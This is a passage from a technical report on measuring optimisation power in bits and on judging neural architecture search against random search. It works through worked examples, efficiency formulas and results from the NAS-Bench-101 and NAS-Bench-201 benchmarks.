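The proof starts with s(x), the score of an optimiser that always produces x. Any distribution over finitely many outcomes is a mixture of such certainties, so by convex-linearity its score is the average of s. By monotonicity, averages of s rank all distributions exactly as averages of u do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that s(x) = k·u(x) + c for some positive k and constant c. The zero requirement fixes c, because s must average zero under P₀. Scaling and translation ensure that k compensates for any change of units, and continuity rules out jumps in k.

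One possible choice of k is 1 ÷ (u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are two reference outcomes and x₁ is the better one. In the comments on *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Mennen had already suggested dividing by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of accuracy among random designs, a network with 97.5% accuracy in the DARTS space would score about 2, based on Yang and colleagues' sample. A commenter on the post by mattmacdermott recommends standard deviations for weak optimisers and, for strong ones, a scale on which the baseline scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1. The commenter also advises dropping bits entirely once the measure uses utilities.

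MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find simple rescalings, like the one with two reference outcomes, uninteresting. They take Proposition 1 as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet both the first six requirements and the seventh, though a subtler choice of k might still work. Such a rescaling may be adequate for comparing searches. But their list doesn't require scores to add up across independent problems, which was a large part of the appeal of bits. They leave additivity for future work.

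They also checked earlier proposals against the first six requirements:

| Measure | Requirements it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's, averaged over results | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted version | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's | translation |
| Garrabrant's | convex-linearity |

The failure of Yudkowsky's measure that matters most for NAS is that it isn't monotonic, so a search can score higher even though the designs it finds are less accurate on average. In an example adapted from the post, a space has three equally likely designs with accuracies of 90%, 93% and 94%. A search that always returns the 93% design scores 0.58 bits. A search that returns the 90% design half the time and the 94% design half the time scores (0 + 1.58)/2 = 0.79 bits, although its average accuracy is 92%.

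One commenter under the first post suggested taking the average result and then asking how often the baseline would do at least as well. If the baseline utilities follow a normal distribution and the average result is one standard deviation above their mean, this gives about 2.65 bits. In the three-design example, both searches get 0.58 bits, because the same two of the three designs reach both 92% and 93%. The search with the lower average now ties with the other instead of beating it.

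The score is not continuous, because ties change it abruptly. With three equally likely designs, a search that returns the single best one scores 1.58 bits. If the second-best design improves until it ties with the best, the score drops to 0.58 bits, although the search still returns the same network. The score also fails the zero requirement, because random draws score more than zero on average.

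Altair's measure came from two wishes in *mathematical measures of optimization power*. The score should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling, and a constant positive score should mean exponential growth, which Altair considered natural for processes that improve themselves. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value achieves both. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt this to a comparison with a baseline:

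Score = (expected utility under P − expected utility under P₀) ÷ |expected utility under P₀|

The score depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Suppose random designs average 90% accuracy and a search finds one with 95%. If utility is accuracy, the score is 5/90, or 5.6%. If utility is minus the error rate, the baseline is −10, the result is −5, and the score is 5/10, or 50%. The two utilities differ only by a constant of 100. Altair tentatively argued for a natural zero, the state of having no resources and so being unable to do anything. A commenter replied that this confuses the utility of the present with resources for increasing utility later.

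### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested dropping convex-linearity and scoring an optimiser by the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have produced an equally good expected result. An action that changes the world a lot for little benefit scores low, because a much smaller change would have achieved the same benefit.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions:

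D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂ (P(x) ÷ Q(x))

D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes the result. If the optimiser's distribution P has higher expected utility than the baseline P₀, Garrabrant's score is the smallest D(P₀‖Q) among all distributions Q with at least the same expected utility as P. If P has lower expected utility than P₀, the score is minus the smallest D(P‖Q) among all Q with at least the same expected utility as P₀.

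Consider a task that can only succeed or fail. The baseline succeeds with probability 1/4 and the optimiser with probability 1/2. The nearest distribution that does as well as the optimiser also succeeds half the time, so the score is

D(P₀‖Q) = ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½) + ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) = −0.25 + 0.44 = 0.19 bits

Under Yudkowsky's measure, a success scores 2 bits and a failure scores 0. The optimiser's expected score is therefore 1 bit, and the baseline's is 0.5 bits. Active information is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The following table extends the example to other success rates, and its last column gives the divergence with its arguments swapped, D(Q‖P₀).

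| Optimiser's success rate | Expected optimisation power | Active information | Garrabrant's score | Garrabrant's score, arguments swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.99 | 4.18 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | infinite | 2.00 |

Guaranteed success scores infinity because the term for failure becomes ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ 0). A code that assumes failure never happens has no codeword for it, but the baseline fails three times in four. With the arguments swapped, the calculation is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits, which agrees with the other two measures. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow infinite scores in their definition and mention that other notions of disturbance are possible. Neither they nor the commenters discuss the order of the arguments or what happens when success is guaranteed.

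The same thing would happen in a tabular benchmark. A search that returned the single best of 1,024 architectures on every run would score infinity in the original order and 10 bits in the swapped one. The swapped order also recovers Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer's model of partial optimisation, since the Q that minimises D(Q‖P₀) for a given expected utility above the baseline's is the baseline reweighted by their factor, e^(θu(x)). The drawback of swapping is that, when the baseline can't succeed at all, an optimiser that succeeds half the time scores infinity instead of the 1 bit it gets in the original order.

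Garrabrant's measure does distinguish Mennen's agents. For the first agent, among the distributions that average 0.9, the one nearest to the uniform baseline gives the three actions probabilities of 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5, and the score is 0.49 bits. The second agent did worse than chance. The smallest disturbance that would raise its average to the 0.37 expected by chance moves about 30% of the probability from its chosen action to the best one, and the score is −0.51 bits.

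Without convex-linearity, single runs no longer have scores that can be averaged. In the success-or-failure task, suppose someone uses the baseline half the time and an optimiser with a 75% success rate the other half. The average of the two scores is 0.40 bits, but the combination succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.19 bits. A researcher would have to estimate the search's average result from many runs before calculating a score.

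### Regret and percentage gain

Measures used in practice count the size of the improvement and are not expressed in bits. In a comment on *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), one reader recommends regret, the difference between the payoff of the best possible strategy and that of the strategy under test. In NAS, regret is the gap in accuracy between the best architecture in the space and the one found. The commenter adds that the comparison can include limits on resources such as running time, but doubts that any definition fits every case, since even a clock or a rock could count as optimising whatever it does.

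The other common measure, which Yang and colleagues used to compare NAS methods, is percentage gain over the average random design. It has the same formula as the baseline version of Altair's measure, with accuracy as the utility, so it also changes if a researcher uses error rates instead.

For two single results in the same space, bits and regret can't disagree about which is better, since both improve with accuracy. They can disagree about averages over several runs, and about results from different spaces. Here is an invented example with two spaces of 1,024 architectures each:

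| | Search 1, in space A | Search 2, in space B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of random designs | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Best accuracy in the space | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of the design returned | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| Rank of the design returned | 64th | 4th |
| Optimisation power | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Regret | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Gain over the random average | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 75% | 57% |

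Search 2 does better on bits and percentage gain. Search 1 does better on regret and on the share of the possible gain, which is the commenter's scale from 0 for the baseline to 1 for the best result. Search 2 found a design that only one random draw in 256 would match, but the three designs it missed include one that is 3 points better. Someone who needs an accurate network from space B therefore has good reason to keep searching, whereas in space A there is almost nothing left to gain.

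But low regret alone is weak evidence of a good search. A single random draw from space A would have an average regret of 0.4 points, far less than search 2's. Regret also depends on the training recipe. If a new recipe halved every difference in accuracy within a space, it would halve the regret too, while the bits and the share of the possible gain would stay the same.

To calculate regret or the share of the possible gain, researchers need to know the best accuracy in the search space. A tabular benchmark records this, but nobody knows it for a space as large as that of DARTS. Percentage gain requires only the average accuracy of a random sample, so researchers can estimate it in a space of any size.

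## How much does random search score, and how is efficiency computed from it?

In Stuart Armstrong's thread *How to measure optimisation power*, the commenter Tim Tyler objected that a measure which ignores the number of trials would "award a brain-dead algorithm full marks" for exhaustive search, and he pointed to a similar objection from Shane Legg. Armstrong replied that time enters the measure indirectly, because the score depends on the outcome a system actually achieves. For example, if somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, the AI scores zero optimisation power if it uses exhaustive search.

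Armstrong's reply works for tasks where unfinished work is worthless, but in NAS, a search that runs out of time can still return the best design it has tested. An exhaustive search that goes through the 1,024 architectures in random order scores about 6.4 bits on average if it has to stop after 50 trainings, and about 9.2 if it has to stop after 500. Tyler likewise pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search gets a different score from ten years of it. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply. That is consistent, but somebody comparing two algorithms wants to know which would do better with the same resources.

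Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that without a penalty for time, an AI agent that can check its own answers, for example by running a proof checker, can succeed by brute force without having learned anything. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute. The first step in applying this to NAS is to find the score random search would reach in a given number of trials.

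### The best of n random draws

Suppose that no two designs tie and that the space is large enough to treat tail fractions as continuous. The tail fraction of a single random draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, because a draw has a 10% chance of landing in the top 10%, a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, and so on. The best of n draws has the smallest of n tail fractions. That fraction is larger than u only if all n of them are, so

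P(smallest tail fraction > u) = (1 − u)ⁿ

Statisticians call this the Beta(1, n) distribution. Its mean is 1/(n + 1), or about 2% for 50 draws.

The average score follows from a property of logarithms. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln U has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The best of n draws corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest. With n bulbs burning, the first fails after an average time of 1/n, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes a further 1. The total is the harmonic number Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

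Expected optimisation power of random search = Hₙ ÷ ln 2 ≈ log₂ n + 0.83

| Random draws | Expected score | Score per draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.44 bits | 1.44 |
| 10 | 4.23 bits | 0.42 |
| 50 | 6.49 bits | 0.13 |
| 100 | 7.48 bits | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 bits | 0.011 |

The formula slightly overestimates random search's average score in a small space. With 50 draws from 1,024 architectures, the exact average is 6.34 bits, because no tail fraction can be smaller than 1/1,024. With 1,000 draws from the same space, the formula gives 10.8 bits, although the maximum possible score is 10.

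Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. The standard deviation is about 1.8 bits for 50 draws and hardly changes for longer searches.

### Two other formulas for random draws

Dembski and Marks calculate how much repeated draws improve the chance of hitting a fixed target. If one draw hits it with probability p, at least one of n draws hits it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to np as long as np is much smaller than 1, so n draws add about log₂ n bits of active information, whatever the size of the space or the target. Doubling the number of draws therefore adds about 1 bit, whether from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024.

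If the target is the four best of the 1,024 architectures, 50 random draws hit it 17.8% of the time. That gives 5.51 bits of active information, close to log₂ 50 = 5.64. A search that hits this target in half of its runs has 7 bits of active information relative to a single draw. If it trains 50 designs per run, random search with the same number of designs would provide 5.51 of those bits, which leaves about 1.5 for the search strategy.

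The approximation fails when the target becomes easy to hit. With 1,000 draws, log₂ n is almost 10 bits, but even certain success would provide only 8 bits.

A third formula comes from work on language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the formula that researchers commonly use for how far this selection moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own:

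Kullback–Leibler divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

A nat is 1.44 bits, so 50 draws give 2.93 nats, or 4.23 bits. The paper shows that the true divergence can be far smaller than the formula gives. In one example, it never exceeds ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases. This can happen when answers tie. If half of all answers are equally good and better than the rest, selection can only remove the worse half.

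*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound, and derives it with the same conversion to exponential variables as above. It also gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n nats, or about 65 bits for 50 draws, for the divergence with its arguments swapped, which is the order Garrabrant's score uses. This bound is large because the original model often writes mediocre answers that best-of-50 almost never returns.

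| What the formula measures | Bits for n draws | 50 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average optimisation power of the best draw | about log₂ n + 0.83 | 6.49 |
| Improvement in the chance of hitting a rare target | about log₂ n | 5.64 |
| Change in the distribution of results | log₂ n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n | 4.23 |

To judge a search, we should subtract random search's average optimisation power, given in the top row, from the search's own. Subtracting log₂ n instead would give random search an average score of 0.83 bits rather than zero.

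### Bits above random search, and speed-up

In the standing example, a search trains 50 of the 1,024 architectures and returns the 4th best, for 8 bits. Bits above random search are the difference between this score and the expected score of random search with the same number of evaluations:

8 − 6.49 = 1.51 bits

We can also ask how long random search would take to do as well. If the result has a tail fraction of 1/256, random search needs 256 draws on average to match or beat it. This is the random-equivalent budget, and dividing it by the number of evaluations used gives the speed-up:

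256 ÷ 50 = 5.1

A speed-up of 5.12 is log₂ 5.12 = 2.36 bits. This is 0.85 bits more than the first answer because the speed-up calculation subtracts log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits from the score, while the first calculation subtracts 6.49 bits.

The gap arises because the speed-up uses the search's own result as its target. Suppose random search makes 50 draws and gets its average score of 6.49 bits. Matching that result would take 2^6.49 = 90 draws on average, so by this calculation random search is 1.8 times as fast as itself. Dividing the speed-up of 5.1 by 1.8 corrects for this and gives 2.8, or 1.51 bits. Bits above random search therefore already include this correction.

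Averaging the speed-ups of many runs makes the bias worse, because a few very lucky runs have huge random-equivalent budgets. In the space of 1,024 designs, the average speed-up of a 50-draw random search over itself is about 3 instead of 1. In a continuous space, the average is infinite.

Neither figure is strong evidence when it comes from a single run. The earlier calculation for a fixed target gave a 17.8% chance that 50 random draws include at least one of the four best designs, so about one random search in six would do at least as well as the search in the example.

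A commenter in another forum discussion of optimisation power proposed a measure that makes this uncertainty visible. Suppose the optimiser had generated N options at random and kept the best. Given the tail fraction u of its choice, how likely is each value of N? For continuous tail fractions, the likelihood is

L(N) = N × (1 − u)^(N − 1)

For u = 1/256, the most likely N is about 256, the same as the random-equivalent budget. But the likelihood is at least half its maximum for every N from 60 to 684, and at N = 50 it is still 44% of the maximum, so the search may well be no better than random.

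More runs narrow the range. With several runs, the most likely N is roughly 1 divided by the average tail fraction, so bad runs reduce it sharply. For example, a search that returned the 4th best of 1,024 designs once and the 64th best once would have an estimated N of about 29. Averaging the two runs' bits instead gives 6, which would put N at 2⁶ = 64.

The commenter also warned against multiplying these numbers. If using optimiser B is like taking the best of N options from a weaker optimiser A, and using optimiser C is like taking the best of M options from B, then using C is not necessarily like taking the best of N × M options from A.

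### Why not divide bits by evaluations?

Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing optimisation power by the resources used has a problem even when the resource is easy to count, because random search scores lower the more draws it makes. It gets 1.44 bits per evaluation from a single draw, but only 0.13 from 50 and 0.011 from 1,000. By this measure, the search in the example, with 8/50 = 0.16 bits per evaluation, is far less efficient than picking one design at random and stopping.

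Dembski and Marks define a similar average, a target's endogenous information divided by the number of queries needed to extract all of it. It has the same drawback, because random search has to double its draws for each further bit. Going from 1 bit to 2 takes about two extra draws, while going from 8 bits to 9 takes about 256.

A search that learns from its results can have a different cost per bit. The theory of evolutionary algorithms has a simple example called LeadingOnes, in which the score of a string of zeros and ones is the number of ones before the first zero. A random string has at least k leading ones with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so reaching k is worth k bits and takes 2ᵏ random draws on average. Randomised local search flips one randomly chosen digit at a time and keeps the new string unless it is worse. A survey of results by Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Target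 Runtime Analysis*, gives its expected time to reach k as kn/2, where n is the length of the string. For a string of 100 digits, that is 50 evaluations per bit:

| Leading ones to reach | Random search | Local search | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 250 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 1,049 |

Local search is about eight times slower than random search at reaching the easiest of these targets and about a thousand times faster at reaching the hardest. An algorithm's speed-up therefore depends on the target, even within a single problem, so anyone reporting a speed-up needs to say which target they used.

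### Measuring the time to a fixed target

Researchers usually compare general-purpose optimisation algorithms in one of two ways. In a fixed-budget test, they give every algorithm the same number of evaluations and compare the quality of the results. In a fixed-target test, they set a quality threshold and count the evaluations each algorithm needs to reach it. Buzdalov and colleagues describe a case where the choice matters. Artificial immune systems, a family of search algorithms, typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the optimum, but have beaten them at relatively small budgets.

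Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer fixed targets to fixed budgets in *COCO*, a description of how their benchmarking platform assesses algorithms. A result such as "ten times faster" has a clear meaning, whereas halving an error might be trivial on one problem and nearly impossible on another. Fixed-target results also stay the same if somebody rescales the quality scores without changing their order, as long as the target is rescaled too. Optimisation power partly addresses their complaint about fixed budgets, because it converts each level of quality into the number of random draws needed to reach it. However, as LeadingOnes shows, a result that is twice as hard for random search may be only slightly harder for another algorithm.

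Some runs never reach the target. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) handles this with the expected running time, which treats a failed run as one that has to start again:

Expected running time = (r − s)/s × B + average evaluations in successful runs

Here r is the number of runs, s is the number that succeed, and B is the maximum number of evaluations per run. Suppose a search finds one of the four best of the 1,024 architectures in half of its runs, after 30 trainings on average, and stops after 50 trainings in the other half. Its expected running time is 50 + 30 = 80 trainings. Random search needs 256 on average, so the speed-up is 3.2. Because the target was fixed in advance, the speed-up of random search over itself would be exactly 1.

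The result depends on when the program stops an unsuccessful run. If failed runs continued to 100 trainings without a hit, the expected running time would be 130 and the speed-up would fall to 2.0. If no run succeeds, the formula has no defined value.

Sala, Baldanzini and Pierini (2017), in *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget*, used random search to set the target for other algorithms to reach. They had in mind engineering problems such as car-crash simulations, where each evaluation takes a lot of computation and finding the true optimum is unrealistic. For each of 25 mathematical test functions, the target was the average best value from 1,000 random samples. They ran nine algorithms 100 times each, with at most 1,000 evaluations per run. On the 50-dimensional versions, their own algorithm needed 379 evaluations on average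 to reach the target, and the next best, JADE, needed 428. The original differential evolution algorithm, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones, needed 9,816.

Such averages can hide uneven performance. One algorithm needed 121 evaluations on one 50-dimensional function but 19,048 on another, where failed runs added many evaluations to the total.

Treating 1,000 evaluations as random search's own time is also misleading. If a function's values follow a normal distribution, a set of 1,000 samples reaches the average best value of such sets only about 45% of the time, so random search needs about 1,700 draws to hit the target. Sala and colleagues concluded that all nine algorithms did worse than random sampling on one function, but the fastest needed 1,198 evaluations in the 50-dimensional version, which may have been better than chance.

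### A measure of search efficiency from biology

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a logarithmic speed-up as a measure of biological intelligence. (This is the biologist Michael Levin, not the levin who proposed the C-score.) They define it as

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of a blind search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

K is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance, and rises by 1 for every tenfold gain in efficiency over chance (3.32 bits). The resources used in the search can be measured in physical units such as joules. The measure has been applied to models of amoebae following a chemical signal and of flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. Under assumptions described as conservative, these organisms search between 200 and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than chance, so K ranges from about 2.3 to 21.

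For our search with a speed-up of 5.1, K would be 0.71 if the blind search drew designs independently. But Chis-Ciure and Levin's blind search is a random walk, which can move only between neighbouring states. If we arranged the 1,024 architectures in a ring and let the blind search step left or right at random, it would take about 175,000 steps on average to find the single best design, compared with 1,024 independent draws. This slower baseline alone would raise the same agent's K for that target by 2.2. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its null model, and they require the blind search to have the same permitted moves and costs as the agent.

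They also show that K adds up across the stages of a search, provided that the stages' speed-ups multiply. This condition fails when a search completes one stage after another. If each of two stages takes a blind search 100 steps and the agent 10, the totals are 200 and 20. K is 1 for each stage, and also 1 rather than 2 for the whole search.

The logarithm of a speed-up may also measure knowledge. Achille and Soatto prove that, for an idealised universal problem-solver, the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from training data equals the algorithmic information that the data shares with the solution. This is roughly how much shorter a program for the solution becomes when it can use the data. By analogy, a speed-up of 5.1 would correspond to 2.36 bits of useful knowledge about where good architectures are. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary NAS programs, which also gain information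 from their own trials.

### Which cost to count

Counting evaluations makes sense when they take far more computing time than any other part of a search. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), which analyses the running times of evolutionary algorithms, states this assumption. Hansen and colleagues prefer evaluations to processor time because processor time also depends on the machine, the programming language and the coding style. They add that users can adjust the results afterwards if an algorithm's own calculations take up most of the time.

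A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gave an example where this adjustment would be essential. One program finds the number y that makes x + y equal to z. Another finds values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. A random guess could have the same chance of success at both tasks. If each program then succeeds on its first attempt, both have the same optimisation power and the same speed-up in evaluations, although one has done a subtraction and the other may have done an enormous calculation.

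In NAS, full training runs usually cost much more than deciding which design to train, so counting trainings is reasonable for methods that train each candidate separately. Weight sharing breaks the link between trainings and compute. Suppose a search trains a supernet with as much compute as four full trainings, uses it to judge all 1,024 designs at negligible cost, and then fully trains the ten that look best. If the best of the ten ranks 4th in the space, the speed-up could be any of these:

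| What we count | Amount | Speed-up over 256 random trainings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate designs fully trained | 10 | 26 |
| Compute, in full trainings | 14 | 18 |
| Designs judged by any method | 1,024 | 0.25 |

Compute is the fairest of the three for comparing whole methods, because the first row leaves out the supernet and the last treats an estimate that takes almost no compute as if it took as much as a full training. But a speed-up of 18 doesn't show that the search strategy is good, since the supernet may account for most of it. To test the strategy alone, random search would need to use the same supernet. Researchers who reuse a supernet for several searches can divide its compute among those searches, but they should say so.

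Ranking searches by wall-clock time instead of compute can reverse their order. Random search draws each design independently of earlier results, so with 256 machines it can train 256 designs in the time it takes to train one. A search that chooses each design from the previous results and trains 50 in sequence takes 50 times as long, even though it uses about a fifth of the compute.

A search's measured spending also depends on when counting stops. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents do research on training data, agents sometimes reached similar final scores with very different amounts of time and money. One agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 7.87% to 15.73% after spending $45.28 on training. By the time it had spent $69.07, its score had fallen to 13.48%. A fixed-target measure would count only the $45.28 spent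 to reach 15.73%. But that model could be identified as the agent's best only after further search, and the full search cost about 50% more.

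## What do searches score where every architecture has been trained?

In a tabular benchmark, researchers can count the tail fraction exactly. Two of the most popular are NAS-Bench-101 (Ying et al., 2019) and NAS-Bench-201 (2020). The conversions into bits below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

### How researchers built the two benchmarks

According to *FreeREA* (2022), a NAS-Bench-101 cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections. Copies of the cell make up most of the network. One node is the input and one is the output. Each of the others performs a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution (which computes each new value from a small patch of the image) or max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each patch). The benchmark's creators trained each of the 423,624 networks on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through the training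 data, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). That makes about 5.1 million training runs. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* estimates that training all the architectures would take about 25 years on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) puts the operations on the cell's six connections instead of its nodes. A connection can be absent, pass its input on unchanged (a skip connection), apply a 3×3 or 1×1 convolution, or average small patches. Fifteen copies of the cell, in three groups of five, form the body of the network. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 designs for 200 passes on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-16-120 (120 classes, with images only 16 pixels wide). In the first release, 7,785 designs had been trained three times, 1,621 twice and 6,219 only once.

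### The highest possible score

The best design in a space of N has a tail fraction of 1/N, so no search can score more than log₂ N bits. Dong and Yang give two counts for NAS-Bench-201 that are smaller than the full number of designs, depending on which equivalent cells they merge.

| What counts as one option | Number | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct networks in NAS-Bench-101 | 423,624 | 18.7 bits |
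| All cells in NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | 13.9 bits |
| The same, merging cells made equivalent by skip connections | 12,751 | 13.6 bits |
| The same, also merging cells made equivalent by absent connections | 6,466 | 12.7 bits |

Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 cells separately, even those that are equivalent. The same network can therefore appear in the table several times with different accuracies, and its highest entry may rank that high by luck.

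These ceilings also assume that every entry is equally likely to be picked at random, but a program that generates random cells may favour some entries. A seven-node NAS-Bench-101 cell has 21 possible forward connections and five inner nodes with three possible operations each, which gives 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, possible descriptions. Many of these describe the same network, and others exceed the limit of nine connections. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) found that sampling descriptions uniformly produced far too many networks from a few parts of the ranking, because networks with many descriptions came up more often.

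Duplicates can also make a comparison between strategies slightly unfair. In *To Share or Not To Share*, Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020) let random search draw only distinct networks, while evolution could test the same network more than once under different descriptions.

The top of the ranking contains many near-ties. Yu and colleagues count two networks as tied if their accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. In one set of NAS-Bench-101 searches, this merged the 3,000 best networks into nine ranks, or 333 networks per rank on average. If 333 networks tied for first place, the ceiling would be −log₂(333/423,624) = 10.3 bits instead of 18.7. Very accurate networks are rare, so the top group is probably smaller than average, and the ceiling with ties counted would then lie between the two figures.

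Architectures can rank differently in different software even when the training recipe is the same. Yu and colleagues rewrote the NAS-Bench-101 training code for another software library and trained ten random architectures three times each. The Kendall tau between the new and old accuracies was 0.81, so about one pair of architectures in ten swapped order.

### Random search, evolution and weight sharing

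Dong and Yang ran four searches on CIFAR-10 that train each candidate separately and judge it by its validation accuracy after 12 passes through the training data. Each search had a budget of 12,000 seconds of simulated training time. They repeated each search 500 times and looked up the final designs' test accuracy on all three datasets. The table gives the average regret in percentage points and includes ResNet, a standard human-designed network, for comparison.

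| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regularised evolution | 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| REINFORCE | 0.52 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| Random search | 0.67 | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| BOHB | 0.76 | 2.66 | 2.89 |
| ResNet | 0.40 | 2.65 | 3.68 |

Regularised evolution discards the oldest designs in its population, REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning method, and BOHB combines Bayesian optimisation with short trial trainings. On CIFAR-10, evolution beat random search by an average of 0.22 points. With 500 runs each, that difference is very unlikely to be luck, but it is smaller than the standard deviations of single runs, which were 0.30 and 0.36 points. If the results are roughly normal, one run of random search would beat one run of evolution about a third of the time. ResNet did better on CIFAR-10 than the average result of any of the four methods.

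The weight-sharing methods mostly did much worse than random search. In all three of its runs, DARTS chose a cell made entirely of skip connections, which reached 54.30% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random search averaged 93.70%. GDAS, a related method that samples operations during training, reached about 93.6%. Dong and Yang warn that settings tuned for other search spaces may not have suited theirs.

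Yu and colleagues later showed how much such settings matter. By tuning the supernet's training, they raised the accuracy of random search with weight sharing from 87.66% to 92.71% on NAS-Bench-201, which is still below that of Dong and Yang's ordinary random search. These results seem to conflict with a survey by Shukla and colleagues, which found that nested-optimisation methods, including DARTS, generally beat sampling. The survey compares accuracies reported in many studies, whereas Dong and Yang used one search space and one final training recipe.

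NAS-Bench-101 leaves more room for improvement over random search. Wen and colleagues trained 2,000 random architectures per search and returned the one with the highest validation accuracy. Its test accuracy averaged 93.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Training 5,000 brought only a small gain. Exhaustive search averaged 94.18%. The best test accuracy in the table is 94.32%, but even exhaustive search usually misses that architecture because another one often has the highest validation accuracy in a single training run. A regret of 0.14 points is therefore about the best anyone can expect from a search that uses one validation result per architecture.

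Their own method trains a small network on 172 random architectures to predict accuracy, applies it to the rest of the space, and fully trains only the most promising designs. They report that it is 22.83 times as sample-efficient as regularised evolution, the best method in the original NAS-Bench-101 paper, which is log₂ 22.83 = 4.5 bits. Comparing the methods by number of trainings is fair here because fitting the predictor takes 25 seconds, while training one CIFAR-10 network takes 32 minutes on average.

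### Local search and training noise

Local search, which can be written in five lines of code, starts from a random design and stops when no neighbour is better. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) compared it with random search, regularised evolution, Bayesian optimisation and BANANAS, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses neural networks to predict accuracy. Each algorithm ran 200 times, with 300 evaluations per run. If local search stopped early, it started again elsewhere or continued from the second-best design it had seen.

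They wanted to know how much of NAS's difficulty comes from noise in training. In the standard version of each benchmark, a search gets the accuracy from one randomly chosen training of a design. In their denoised version, it gets the average of three trainings. They describe every NAS-Bench-201 design as having three trainings, but in the first release not all designs did. They also used NAS-Bench-301, which predicts accuracies for the DARTS space instead of recording them, so it allows finer control of the noise.

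Local search beat all the other algorithms on the denoised versions of NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, but only did about as well as Bayesian optimisation on the standard versions. White and colleagues conclude that some complicated NAS algorithms may mainly be ways of coping with noise. However, every algorithm did worse on the denoised version of ImageNet-16-120, which doesn't fit this account. White and colleagues attribute this to the very high initial noise, but that doesn't explain why averaging would make the results worse.

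They then ran local search from each of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201 until it stopped, using the CIFAR-10 accuracies. For comparison, they repeated this with random numbers in place of the accuracies.

| Version | Local optima | Average rounds per run | Runs that reach the best design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoised | 21 | 5.36 | 47.4% |
| Standard | 55 | 4.97 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 2.56 | 0.717% |

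A local optimum is a design that beats all its neighbours, so local search stops there even if better designs exist elsewhere. Each design has 24 neighbours, because each of its six connections can change to any of four other options. If accuracies were random numbers, each design would have a 1 in 25 chance of beating all 24 neighbours. That predicts 625 local optima among the 15,625 designs, close to the reported 616. Real accuracies produce far fewer because similar designs tend to have similar accuracies. Noise partly hides that similarity and creates extra local optima.

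### Converting the results into bits

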